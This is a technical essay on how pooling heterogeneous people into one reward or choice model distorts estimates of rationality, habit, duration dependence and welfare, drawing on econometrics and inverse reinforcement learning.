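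Even with fixed payoffs, though, the pooled estimate only tends to fall below the average $\beta$. Suppose drivers choose among ten routes, one of which is worth one unit more than each of the other nine. The chance of taking the best route is $e^\beta/(e^\beta + 9)$, which is convex until $\beta$ reaches $\log 9$, about 2.2. Below that point, Jensen's inequality pushes the pooled estimate above the average. If half the drivers choose at random and half have $\beta = 2$, they take the best route on 27.5% of trips, and the pooled estimate is 1.23, although the average $\beta$ is 1. So an analyst whose demonstrators face many bad options and a single good one can't assume that the estimate is too low.

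Golman's result concerns how far apart the options seem. With two roads and shared payoffs, the pooled fit still ranks the roads correctly, since everyone takes the better one more than half the time. But it can rank options wrongly when people choose more carefully in some comparisons than in others. Suppose routes A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 units to everybody. Drivers are careful when comparing B with C ($\beta = 3$), but choose almost at random when comparing A with B or C ($\beta = 0.2$). They then choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time.

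If the file has the same number of comparisons for each pair, the pooled fit matches each route's total wins and ranks the routes by that total. B's win rates add up to 1.40 and A's to 1.15, so the fitted reward ranks B first even though every driver prefers A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when attention differs between pairs, the fitted reward can be wrong even with unlimited data.

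### Drivers who want opposite things

Now suppose that all the drivers are careful but they disagree. Seventy percent of them take road A with probability 0.95, and the other 30% take road B with probability 0.95. The overall share of trips on A is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and under the softmax rule they equal $\beta$ times the gap in value. The pooled log-odds in favor of A are $\log(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$. Each driver's own log-odds in favor of the road she prefers are $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, so the pooled fit makes preferences look about a quarter as strong as they are. An analyst who fixes the reward gap at one unit will estimate a low $\beta$ and conclude that drivers make mistakes on 32% of trips, when they actually make them on 5%. If the population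 were evenly split, the pooled log-odds would be zero and every driver would seem to be choosing at random.

The earlier explanation about care does not fit these drivers, because a driver with any positive $\beta$ takes the worse road less than half the time. A driver who takes B on nineteen trips out of twenty must prefer it or have a false belief about the roads. But the analyst can see this only if the data include several trips per driver.

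Methods for spotting unreliable workers face the same ambiguity. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, ranks items from crowd workers' paired comparisons while allowing for differences in the workers' reliability. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes it as effectively a mixture of two models, one with reward $r$ and one with $-r$. Someone who answers according to $-r$ may be clicking the wrong buttons on purpose, or may dislike what most of the others like. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so an analyst who calls the difference "reliability" is choosing to treat $r$ as the true reward.

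Opposed tastes don't always flatten the reward in this way. With only two options, the pooled fit can adjust only the size and direction of the difference in reward between them. In the earlier example with three routes, however, disagreement produced large negative weights, which don't look like indifference.

### Tastes that the data leave out

Economists know a related effect as attenuation. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, studied it for the probit model, which resembles the softmax rule for two options but has normally distributed noise. Suppose a driver takes the ring road when

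$$b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \varepsilon > 0$$

where $x_1$ is the number of minutes it saves, $x_2$ is her lasting dislike of town traffic, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The file records $x_1$ but not $x_2$, and the two are unrelated.

If the analyst leaves $x_2$ out, its effect joins the noise. The noise now has the variance $C^2 + b_2^2\,\mathrm{var}(x_2)$ instead of $C^2$. But choices reveal values only relative to the noise, so the model fixes the variance at $C^2$ by assumption (1 for probit and $\pi^2/3$, about 3.29, for the softmax rule). It can accommodate the extra noise only by dividing everything else by the same factor:

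$$b_1^{\text{pooled}} = \frac{b_1}{\sqrt{1 + b_2^2\,\mathrm{var}(x_2)/C^2}}$$

Omitting an unrelated variable here makes the drivers seem to care less about minutes than they do, which would not happen in ordinary linear regression. The formula is exact for probit when $x_2$ is normally distributed.

Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, checked how well the formula works for the softmax case. He simulated samples of 3,000 choices in which the recorded variable, the omitted variable and the noise contributed equally to the variation. The formula predicts that the coefficient on the recorded variable will fall from 1 to about 0.7. Over 100 samples, it fell to 0.66 when the omitted variable was normally distributed. It fell to 0.61, the largest drop among the six distributions he tried, when the omitted variable took just two values, each for half the sample. Of the six, this distribution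 is the closest to having two types of driver.

Yet omitting the variable did not change the predicted effect of a small change in the recorded variable, averaged over the sample. The effect was 0.129 with or without the omitted variable in the model, and with two types it was 0.121 both times. Jeffrey Wooldridge had already proved the equivalent result for probit with a normal omitted variable. Smaller coefficients reduce the predicted effect, but they also pull the predicted probabilities toward one half, where a given change in value moves choices the most, and the two effects cancel. The relative sizes of the remaining coefficients also stay the same. The attenuated model may therefore be good enough for an economist who only wants to know how traffic as a whole would respond to a slightly faster ring road, but it is a poor guide to how much any one driver wants to save time.

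In the 70/30 example, attenuation accounts for only part of the shrinkage. Opposed tastes cancel, so the average of the drivers' own log-odds is $0.7 \times 2.94 - 0.3 \times 2.94 \approx 1.18$. Treating the spread around that average as noise lowers it further. The attenuation formula gives 0.66 rather than the true pooled value of 0.75 because it assumes normally distributed tastes, and two opposed camps are far from normal.

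### The dispute over scale and taste

Researchers who study consumer choice have argued for years about whether differences in tastes or in $\beta$ matter more. They call differences in $\beta$ scale heterogeneity, because a person with a larger $\beta$ has larger weights on everything. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues examined the claim that much of the apparent variety in people's tastes is only a difference in scale, meaning that some consumers choose more randomly than others. They built a model that allowed both kinds of difference and compared it with simpler models on ten data sets.

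Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, reply that no such model can separate the two. Mixed logit is the softmax rule with weights that vary across people. If person $n$ has tastes $\alpha_n$ and scale $\sigma_n$, her choices depend on the recorded attributes $x$ only through the product $\sigma_n\alpha_n$. Variation in scale makes all the weights rise and fall together, so they are correlated in the data, but weights can also be correlated for other reasons.

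In one of their examples, buyers of efficient appliances can get a rebate or a loan. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to loans, which makes the two weights positively correlated. Others want a rebate because they don't want to borrow, which lowers the correlation. Differences in scale raise it again. An analyst who finds a correlation of 0.3 can't tell from the choices how much of it came from each source.

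Researchers usually apply the generalized model with a single parameter for all correlation between weights, while a full mixed logit with $K$ weights has $K(K-1)/2$ correlation parameters. Hess and Train note that the single parameter captures whatever correlation exists, so a statistically significant estimate does not show that people differ in scale. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, add that a model with separate scale and taste terms may fit better only because multiplying two distributions gives a more flexible one.

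Hess and Train have the stronger argument, because it rests on algebra and more data would not change it. But differences in scale and taste can sometimes be distinguished. Pure scale differences multiply all of a person's weights by the same positive number, so they can't explain why one driver cares only about minutes and another only about fuel, or why two people's weights have opposite signs. With repeated choices, an analyst can often reject the hypothesis that people differ only in scale, but can't split the remaining variation into a part due to scale and a part due to taste.

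Outside information helps, and Hess and Rose exempt models that link scale to something the analyst has measured about the person or the situation. They warn, though, that taste differences linked to the same measurement could still get mixed in. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the rationality of the people who judge a language model's answers depend on recorded context, but assumes they all share the same underlying reward. If experts and beginners want different answers, the model has to treat the disagreement as a difference in expertise.

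### The case for erring low

A pooled $\beta$ that is too low may still be acceptable in practice, because overestimating it is worse. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues give good evidence for this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They simulated people moving around a grid of colored tiles and inferred the reward for each color using the true $\beta$, a value estimated from separate calibration tasks, or a default of 1. When the simulated person was noisier than the default, the inferred reward led to much worse behavior. When the person was more careful than the default, the resulting behavior was about as good as with the true value.

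They explain that a high $\beta$ makes the learner overconfident. If a person makes a choice $\ell$ units worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta\ell}$. For a driver who slips and takes a road two units worse, this bound is about 14% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.005% at $\beta = 5$. At the higher value, one slip is nearly enough to rule out the true reward. If a person never slips, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any $\beta$. This doesn't guarantee that the learner can identify it, because at $\beta = 0$ every reward fits equally well.

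They also found that underestimating $\beta$ made the inferred reward values less accurate, even where the resulting behavior was just as good. When the learner could choose which kind of question to ask, it needed accurate values of $\beta$ to choose well. In one test, comparisons had a true $\beta$ of 10 and demonstrations had one of 0.1, and assuming 1 for both led the learner to choose poorly. The user study had only seven participants, so most of the evidence is from simulation.

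Fitting $\beta$ can help even when the errors are systematic. For simulated people who were both shortsighted and too focused on intense moments, using the default $\beta$ lost 37% of the achievable reward, measured relative to random behavior, compared with 11% for a fitted $\beta$ and 5% for a correct model of the biases. Fitting $\beta$ did not help for simulated people who were too optimistic.

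Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, are more pessimistic about treating systematic behavior as noise. They simulated people with several known biases and inferred their rewards while assuming softmax choice with $\beta = 10$. The inferred rewards could be worse than the initial guess. This may be partly due to the high $\beta$, which Ghosal and colleagues would expect to make the inference worse.

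But their other main finding doesn't depend on it. With a correct model of the bias, an irrational person could reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational one, because her behavior varied more with what she wanted. In their example, a shortsighted driver pulls out to overtake only if she values speed, while a farsighted driver merges in the same way whatever her preference. Treating the overtaking as noise would lose that information. They also found that a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often beat the softmax assumption by a wide margin. Similarly, even a rough division of a mixed population into types might recover information that a single $\beta$ discards, but they did not test this.

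In all these experiments, each simulated person has one true reward. Guessing a low $\beta$ works because it keeps the learner from ruling out that reward before more evidence arrives. When drivers want different things, no single reward is true of everyone, and more trips only make the learner more confident in the pooled reward. The advice to guess low is therefore sound when drivers differ in how carefully they choose, but it offers much less protection when they differ in what they want.

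### What a flattened reward loses

In the 70/30 population, the pooled reward puts A ahead of B by 0.75 units if the analyst sets $\beta$ to 1. Suppose the city introduces a toll on A, and the analyst knows from another source that it costs every driver 0.75 units. The pooled reward predicts that traffic will split evenly, but about 64% of drivers would still take A, because most of those who like A like it so much that the toll wouldn't deter them. The prediction is wrong because it combines a flattened reward with a cost measured on a different scale. If the toll had varied in the original data, the fit would have shrunk its weight as well, and the forecast for a small toll would have been roughly right on average, as in Cramer's simulations.

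A planner that must choose one road for everyone will choose A, the majority's preference. The flattening doesn't affect that decision, but it hides the fact that 30% of drivers lose 2.94 units whenever they have to take A.

Mistaking differences in preference for noise does the most harm when a system tries to correct people's errors. If drivers agree about which road is better and differ only in how carefully they choose, steering everyone onto that road helps them. An analyst who believes this about the 70/30 population will regard the 32% of trips on B as mistakes that each lose 0.75 units, and will expect preventing them to gain 0.24 units per trip. But if everyone were steered onto A, the drivers who prefer A would gain about 0.15 units per trip, because they occasionally take B by mistake, and those who prefer B would lose about 2.8. If the drivers' units are comparable, the average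 loss is 0.74 units per trip.

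## Why fixed differences between people look like habit

If an analyst fits one reward to all the drivers and leaves out their past choices, lasting differences between drivers are treated as noise. But the data may show a pattern in this noise, because a driver who took the fast road yesterday will probably take it again today. An analyst who notices this will naturally add yesterday's choice to the model. If the model still gives all the drivers one reward, the repetition will look like habit, even if no driver has one.

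Economists use "state dependence" to mean the effect of a past choice on a present one. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gives two reasons why people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. In true state dependence, the experience changes a person's preferences, prices or constraints, so she behaves differently from an otherwise identical person who did not have it. In spurious state dependence, people differ in lasting ways that the data leave out, and their past experience is only evidence of those differences.

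Heckman explains the difference with urns. Each person draws a ball from her own urn every period, and the event happens to her if the ball is red. If all the urns have the same contents and everyone puts the ball back, past draws don't predict future ones. If the urns differ, a person's past draws do predict her next one, even though the contents of her urn never change. Alternatively, everyone might start with identical urns and add red balls after each red draw, so that past draws change the odds of future ones. Or some of the balls might be replaced at random between draws, regardless of the color drawn. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, but still don't cause it.

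The distinction matters for policy. In a 1970s dispute that Heckman cites, Edmund Phelps argued that short-term measures against unemployment also lower it in the long run, because people who keep their jobs keep gaining experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed instead that some people are simply more prone to unemployment than others, in which case the same measures have no lasting effect.

### A habit that nobody has

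Consider again the drivers who choose between a fast road and a slow one every day. Half of them take the fast road with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, and yesterday's choice has no effect on anyone. Across the whole file, the probability that a driver takes the fast road today, given that she took it yesterday, is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.82$$

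If a driver took the slow road yesterday, the probability that she takes the fast road today is 0.18. Drivers repeat yesterday's choice 82% of the time because nine in ten of yesterday's fast-road users belong to the group that nearly always takes the fast road.

Now suppose the analyst fits a logit model, which is the softmax rule for two options, with yesterday's choice as a regressor. The coefficient is the difference between the log-odds after a fast trip and the log-odds after a slow one:

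$$\log\frac{0.82}{0.18} - \log\frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 3.03$$

Within each group the true coefficient is zero. The error can be large in real data too. In Heckman's employment records for older married women, ignoring lasting differences between the women inflated the estimated effect of recent work about tenfold.

The estimate causes harm when somebody acts on it. Suppose the fast road charges a toll, and its operator gives every driver one free trip, which they all take. The pooled model predicts that 82% of them will take the fast road the next day, but the actual share will be 50%, as it was before. The model also predicts that the effect will fade gradually, to 70% the day after and 63% the day after that. Including later days, the predicted increase adds up to nearly 0.9 extra paid trips per driver. An operator who relied on this prediction could spend a lot of money on free trips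 and gain nothing.

A voluntary trial would not expose the mistake. If drivers choose whether to try the road, those who try it will mostly be people who like it, and they may well come back about as often as the model predicts.

Spurious habit also distorts other estimates. Heckman's example is the effect of children on whether a woman works. If children keep some women out of work for years, a pooled regression attributes part of their absence this year to their absence last year, and so understates the effect of the children. For the drivers, it would likewise understate the effect of a recorded fact such as living far from the fast road.

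### Evidence in the order of choices

The order of a driver's trips can help distinguish habit from taste. Suppose a driver took the fast road on exactly one of the last two days. A driver with the habit that the pooled model describes will take the fast road today with probability 0.82 if she took it yesterday, and 0.18 if she took it the day before. For the actual drivers, the probability is 0.5 in both cases, because the two groups are equally likely to produce one fast trip and one slow trip.

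Heckman traces the need for individual histories to Bates and Neyman's 1951 work on accident-prone people. Earlier researchers had failed to separate the two explanations using only each person's number of accidents.

Even complete histories are not always enough, though. Take an urn with one red and one black ball, and after every draw put the ball back with another of the same color. The past clearly affects the future here. But the probability of drawing red, red, black is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$, and the probability of red, black, red is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac24$, which is also $\tfrac1{12}$. The order makes no difference. In fact, the records from many such urns have exactly the same distribution as those from a population with unchanging urns whose shares of red balls are spread evenly between 0 and 1. So an analyst can separate habit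 from taste only by assuming something about the form of the habit, for instance that yesterday's choice matters more than last month's. (Heckman's version adds balls only after a red draw, and in that case the order does matter.)

### Why people seem to settle in

The same error affects data on how long people stay in a job, out of work or with a supplier. The hazard is the rate at which people leave among those who have not yet left. The lecture notes *Duration Models* (2023) define negative duration dependence as a hazard that falls with time. A falling hazard can be mistaken for evidence that people become attached to what they have.

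Suppose all the drivers buy a monthly pass for the fast road. Half of them cancel with probability 0.5 each month and the other half with probability 0.1, however long they have had the pass.

| Month | Passes left per 100, quick to cancel | Passes left per 100, slow to cancel | Pooled cancellation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 25 | 81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 72.9 | 0.16 |

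The pooled rate falls toward 0.10, although no driver's rate changes. The drivers who are quick to cancel leave first, so the others make up a growing share of the remaining passes.

A short calculation gives the speed of the fall. Let $\bar h_t$ and $\mathrm{Var}_t(h)$ be the mean and variance of the individual rates among those who still have a pass in month $t$. A driver with rate $h$ remains with probability $1-h$, so next month's mean is

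$$\bar h_{t+1} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t[h(1-h)]}{\mathbb{E}_t[1-h]} = \bar h_t - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(h)}{1-\bar h_t}$$

In the first month the variance is 0.04 and the mean is 0.3, which gives a fall of 0.057. Since a variance cannot be negative, this sorting can never raise the pooled rate. If the pooled rate rises, at least some people's own rates must be rising, but it can fall without anyone's own rate falling.

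The operator might conclude that drivers become loyal by the third month, and offer a discount to anyone who commits to staying for the first two months. If everyone accepted, the pooled table would predict that 19% of them cancel in month three. The true figure would be 30%, because the drivers who would have left earlier are still there.

With a single spell per person, the analyst cannot use the order of choices, but recorded differences between people can help. Suppose a random half of the drivers get a permanent discount, which halves each one's cancellation rate. In the first month, the pooled rate with the discount is exactly half the rate without it. By the third month it is 65%, because the group without the discount has lost more of its cancellation-prone drivers. If there were no other lasting differences between drivers and everyone's rate really fell with time, the ratio would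 stay at one half.

Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, set out the general version. In their model, the probability that a person with recorded traits $x$ is still there at time $t$ is

$$S(t|x) = \int e^{-Z(t)\,\phi(x)\,\theta}\,dG(\theta)$$

Here $Z(t)$ captures true duration dependence, $\phi(x)$ the effect of the recorded traits, and $\theta$ an unrecorded trait with distribution $G$. The analyst can learn $\phi$ from the start of the spells, before any sorting has happened, and then use later departures to separate $Z$ from $G$. This works if $G$ has a finite mean, or if its tail meets a condition that Heckman and Burton Singer gave in 1984. Without some such restriction, infinitely many combinations of $Z$, $\phi$ and $G$ fit the data equally well. Heckman and Taber also give a case where the model is identified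 in the usual sense but cannot be estimated consistently.

### Records that start in the middle

Fitting several types, as in the mixture likelihood from the first section, is an obvious way to avoid these errors. However, that likelihood gives every driver the same probability $\rho_k$ of belonging to type $k$, whatever state she was in when the record began. This is wrong if drivers were already choosing roads before then, because those who start on the fast road are mostly the ones who like it. Economists call this the initial-conditions problem.

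The problem is severe in short records. Suppose the analyst has only two days of data and uses the first day's choice as a regressor for the second. She allows for two types of driver but assumes that a driver's first choice is unrelated to type. Her model can then attribute the link between the two days only to habit. The estimated coefficient will be at least 3.03, the value she would get by assuming that all drivers were alike. It can be larger because mixing types flattens the effect of any given coefficient, as in the previous section. With more days per driver the error shrinks, because the later choices reveal the driver's type whatever she assumes about the first.

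If the analyst knew that nobody had a habit, she could treat the first recorded choice like all the others. But if habits might exist, that choice may depend on the unrecorded one before it, and so on back to the driver's first trip. Heckman notes that an exact solution generally needs the person's entire history. He instead predicted the person's earlier experience from characteristics such as education and family background.

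Later researchers mostly approximate the relation between the first choice and the type. Arulampalam and Stewart (2008) compared three such approximations, by Heckman, Orme and Wooldridge, on unemployment data and in simulations. None was best in every case, and all three usually worked adequately unless there were very few periods.

The analyst also has to choose the number of types. *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity* reports that many studies allow at most two, or stop adding types when they run into computational problems. In *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, Bunting (2023) shows that choices can reveal the number of types if it is finite. His proof relies on assumptions about payoffs and taste shocks, and on a recorded variable that changes continuously and affects what people want. He also offers an estimator that spreads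 many types over a fixed grid, so the analyst can choose their number for accuracy without claiming that the population contains that many types.

All of these models assume that a driver's type is permanent. If her tastes drift, as in Heckman's urn with randomly replaced balls, her recent choices will predict today's choice better than her older ones do. A model with permanent types may then attribute the recent choices' extra predictive power to habit.

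### Canceling out the person

An alternative is to give each driver her own intercept, which represents her lasting taste for the fast road. This works when each driver's record is long. When it is short, the model can make a driver with no habit seem to avoid repeating her choices. Suppose she used the fast road on two of four days. If the first day was one of them, only one of the other three was, so the chance that she used it again on the second day is one third, which is below her average of one half. Adding more drivers does not help, because each one adds another poorly estimated intercept. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameters problem.

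There is a way to remove the intercept without estimating it. Let driver $i$ have the log-odds $\alpha_i + b\,y_{t-1}$ of taking the fast road, where $y_{t-1}$ is 1 if she took it yesterday and 0 otherwise. Consider drivers whose first recorded day was slow, and compare two patterns over the four days, 0011 and 0101. Given the first 0, their probabilities are

$$P(0011) = \frac{e^{2\alpha_i + b}}{(1+e^{\alpha_i})^2(1+e^{\alpha_i+b})}, \qquad P(0101) = \frac{e^{2\alpha_i}}{(1+e^{\alpha_i})^2(1+e^{\alpha_i+b})}$$

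The ratio is $e^b$ for every driver, whatever her taste. The analyst can therefore estimate $b$ by counting the drivers who show each pattern and taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. If the pooled estimate of 3.03 were right, 0011 would be about 21 times as common as 0101. In the actual population the two are equally common, so the estimate of $b$ is zero.

The method works because the two patterns have the same first choice, the same last choice and the same number of fast trips. Together these are a sufficient statistic for the driver's taste, so once the analyst knows them, the order of the trips adds no information about $\alpha_i$. The analyst therefore needs no assumption about how tastes are distributed or how they relate to the first choice. But the method leaves most of the data unused. Only four of the sixteen possible four-day patterns are informative (the other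 two are 1100 and 1010), and only about 3% of the drivers in the example show one of them.

People who plan ahead seem to pose a harder problem, because a driver's taste also affects how she values the future. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, show that the approach still works if the only link with the past is the last choice. The value to driver $i$ of choosing $y$ is then

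$$\alpha_i(y) + \beta(y, y_{t-1}) + \delta_i V_i(y)$$

where $\beta$ contains the switching cost, $\delta_i$ is her discount factor and $V_i(y)$ is what she expects from tomorrow onward. Since $V_i(y)$ depends on today's choice but not on yesterday's, it can be added to $\alpha_i(y)$, and both cancel together. If payoffs also depend on how long she has kept to the same road, the expected future depends on her taste and that duration jointly. Some parameters that the analyst could recover for shortsighted people are then out of reach.

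The approach does not work if drivers differ in how strongly the past affects them, because that difference is not part of an intercept. It also cancels people's tastes, so it does not estimate them. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that most forecasts of behavior under new conditions also require the distribution of tastes, and estimating that distribution brings back the assumptions the method was meant to avoid.

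Recorded circumstances can depend on past choices, which economists call feedback. For instance, a navigation app might recommend the fast road more often to drivers who used it yesterday. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Shin, 2026) lets each driver have her own unknown feedback rule, in which today's recommendation depends on yesterday's recommendation and choice. To cancel that rule, the analyst must compare only records in which each sequence of recommendation, choice and next recommendation occurs the same number of times. With three choices after the initial one, this comparison identifies the effect of yesterday's choice. But it cannot identify the effect of the recommendation, however long the records are, because the driver took the fast road after the app recommended it equally often in all the records being compared.

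Shin proves for a simplified model that no method can pin down the effect without further assumptions. Stéphane Bonhomme and colleagues had found similar failures in 2023, and in 2025 they described which statistical conditions hold regardless of both tastes and feedback. Economists can therefore sometimes measure habit without knowing what people want, but they need stronger assumptions to measure how people respond to something that also responds to them.

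### Rewards that can see the past

In inverse reinforcement learning, whether a pooled fit finds a false habit depends on what the analyst puts into the state. Suppose the state includes yesterday's road, and the reward can contain a preference for either road and a cost $c$ of switching. The two roads are equally popular in the mixed population, so the fit finds no preference between them. The log-odds of staying on yesterday's road are then simply $c$, and

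$$c = \log\frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 1.52$$

This holds for any discount factor, because the expected future reward is the same from either road. (The logit coefficient was twice as large because it compared a day after a fast trip with a day after a slow one.) The actual drivers have no switching cost, and each prefers one of the roads by $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ units. The fitted reward instead describes drivers with a strong habit and no preference between the roads. A route planner trained on this reward would keep a driver on whichever road she started with, even if she belonged to the group that prefers the other one.

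Leaving yesterday's road out of the state removes the false switching cost. The fitted reward is then the same for every road, so it predicts that every driver chooses at random each day. Both versions describe the population poorly, but they are wrong about different things.

| | Actual drivers | Reward with yesterday's road | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday's choice | 82% | 82% | 50% |
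| Take the fast road the day after everyone's free trip | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Never take the fast road in ten days | 17% | 8% | 0.1% |

The reward without history correctly predicts the free trip, but it predicts almost none of the drivers who never use the fast road. The reward with history predicts only about half of them, because the drivers it models occasionally switch roads and then tend to stay on the new one. Later sections use simulations with known rewards and data on brand choice to show how much this matters in practice.

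An analyst can't always remove every record of the past, because ordinary physical states also depend on earlier choices. A car's speed as it enters a bend partly reflects how its driver likes to drive. If drivers in a hurry arrive fast and stay fast, while drivers saving fuel arrive slowly and stay slow, an analyst who fits one reward function to both groups with speed as a feature may conclude that going fast makes people want to go faster. The analyst can't drop speed from the state, because the car's motion depends on it.

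A mixture of rewards would help here if the probability of each type can depend on the record's starting speed. Otherwise the initial-conditions problem returns. It is worst when an engineer cuts long drives into short clips and discards the drivers' identities, because each clip then starts in a state that already reflects its driver's tastes.

If the analyst can intervene, a more direct test is to send a random half of the drivers down the fast road for one day and the rest down the slow road, then compare what the two groups choose the next day. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of tastes on average, so any difference beyond chance comes from the trip. This test can detect even a habit that works like the urn with added balls, which no amount of data collected without intervening would reveal.

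## What economics found about representative agents

The drivers in the last section seemed to have a habit as a group, though none of them had one individually. Macroeconomists see the same pattern in national data. Kirman's *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) describes figures in which a country's consumption seems to depend on incomes from many past years. Marco Lippi showed that such figures can come from a varied population whose members respond only to this year's income and perhaps last year's. Economists often explain aggregate figures with a representative agent, a single imagined decision maker whose choices stand for everyone's. A pooled reward also describes such an agent, and economists have worked out in some detail when a population of rational people behaves like one rational person.

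### When total demand looks like one person's

Let $D_i(p, y_i)$ be the bundle of goods that person $i$ buys at prices $p$ with income $y_i$. A representative consumer who receives everybody's income and buys what they buy in total must satisfy

$$D\Big(p, \sum_i y_i\Big) = \sum_i D_i(p, y_i)$$

however the income is divided. The left side depends only on total income, so moving a dollar from one person to another can't change what the population buys. Suppose a hurrying driver spends 30 cents of an extra dollar on fuel and a fuel saver spends 10. Moving a dollar from the second driver to the first then raises total spending on fuel by 20 cents, and no single consumer with the same total income would behave that way. To rule this out, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way at every level of income, so demand must have the form

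$$D_i(p, y_i) = a_i(p) + b(p)\, y_i$$

This is William Gorman's 1953 condition. An Engel curve plots how much of a good a person buys against her income, and the condition requires everyone's Engel curves to be parallel straight lines. People can differ in $a_i$, but they must share $b$. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, explain that preferences must then take one of two forms: either extra income goes entirely to one catch-all good, or everybody wants goods in the same proportions at every income.

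Economists can relax the condition by restricting how incomes change. For example, if each person's share of total income is fixed, people can want goods in different proportions, as long as each person's proportions don't depend on her income. But Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, notes that a typical economy with more than two goods still has no representative consumer, because a small change in tastes is enough to eliminate one.

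### How little individual rationality implies

Without restrictions like these, knowing that each person is rational reveals little about the total. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu established this in the early 1970s for an economy in which people start with goods and trade them. A person's excess demand is what she wants at the going prices minus what she already has. Summing over everyone gives $Z(p)$, which has three properties:

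1. It varies continuously with prices.
2. The value of what people want equals the value of what they have, so $p \cdot Z(p) = 0$.
3. Only relative prices matter, so $Z(\lambda p) = Z(p)$ for any positive $\lambda$.

Debreu proved that these are the only properties it must have. For any function with all three, and any positive lower limit on prices, some population of textbook consumers has exactly that function as its total excess demand at all prices above the limit.

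A population's combined choices can be inconsistent even when each member's choices are consistent. As an example, two commuters each have $60 to spend on bus and train tickets.

| | Bus $1, train $2 | Bus $2, train $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 bus, 30 train | 19 bus, 22 train |
| Ben | 22 bus, 19 train | 30 bus, 0 train |
| Together | 22 bus, 49 train | 49 bus, 22 train |

At the first prices, the pair spend $120 and pass up their second basket, which would have cost $93. At the second prices, they pass up their first basket, which would also have cost $93. A single consumer who made these choices would prefer each basket to the other. But Ann's own choices are consistent. She prefers her second basket, since she chose it when she could have bought her first for $30. She didn't buy it at the first prices because it would have cost $63, which was more than she had. Ben is also consistent,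 but he prefers his first basket and couldn't afford it at the second prices.

Ann and Ben are unusual in that Ann buys fewer train tickets when they get cheaper and Ben does the same with bus tickets. If each person's purchases moved against prices on balance, which economists call the law of demand, total purchases would too, and the contradiction could not arise with fixed incomes. But making people more alike does not generally prevent such contradictions. Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that Debreu's result holds even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

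Total demand is sometimes better behaved when people are less alike. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that it obeys the law of demand if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below, even when individuals' demand doesn't obey that law. Kirman considers that income distribution unrealistic, but mentions a later argument by Hildenbrand that doesn't need it. Jean-Michel Grandmont obtained well-behaved total demand from very widely spread preferences, assuming only that consumers stay within their budgets, not that they are rational. Kirman remarks that if preferences are spread widely enough, the economy behaves like one agent with textbook preferences who resembles nobody in it. So a population's behavior can look rational or irrational whether or not its members are rational.

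### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Even if a representative consumer buys exactly what the population buys at every price and income, her utility can rise when every actual consumer becomes worse off, as Dow and Werlang show in *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer*. Michael Jerison had given the first numerical example in 1984, but a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have removed the disagreement between her and the actual consumers. The disagreement in Dow and Werlang's example was larger, but their example required people's incomes to jump at certain prices.

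Jerison's 1997 example is large and needs no jump. Two consumers always have equal incomes. At the start, each has an income of 1 and both goods cost 1. The price of the first good then rises to $t$. One consumer spends about 81% of his income on that good, and needs an income of $t^{0.807}$ to stay as well off as before. The other uses three units of the first good with every unit of the second, and needs $(3t+1)/4$. If the price doubles, both need 1.75, but at prices in between they need slightly different amounts, such as 1.387 and 1.375 at a price of 1.5.

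Jerison then changed their tastes so that a consumer who is worse off than at the start buys much less of the first good. When the price doubles, both consumers still need 75% more income to be as well off as they were at the start.

The representative's needs do change. The compensation anyone needs for a small price rise is the rise times the amount they buy, and the representative buys the average of what the two consumers buy. At the start they buy 0.81 and 0.75 units, so her income has to rise at a rate of 0.78 per unit of price increase. This is too slow for the first consumer, who falls slightly short and buys less. The average drops, so the representative needs less compensation for the next price rise. Soon the second consumer also falls short, and their purchases of the first good collapse. By the time the price has doubled, the representative needs only 12% more income.

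If the price doubled and incomes rose by 50%, the representative would therefore prefer the new situation, but both actual consumers would prefer the old one. An economist could not detect this conflict from total purchases, because the representative's choices match those totals perfectly. Kirman concludes that economists have no right to judge policies by a representative's preferences.

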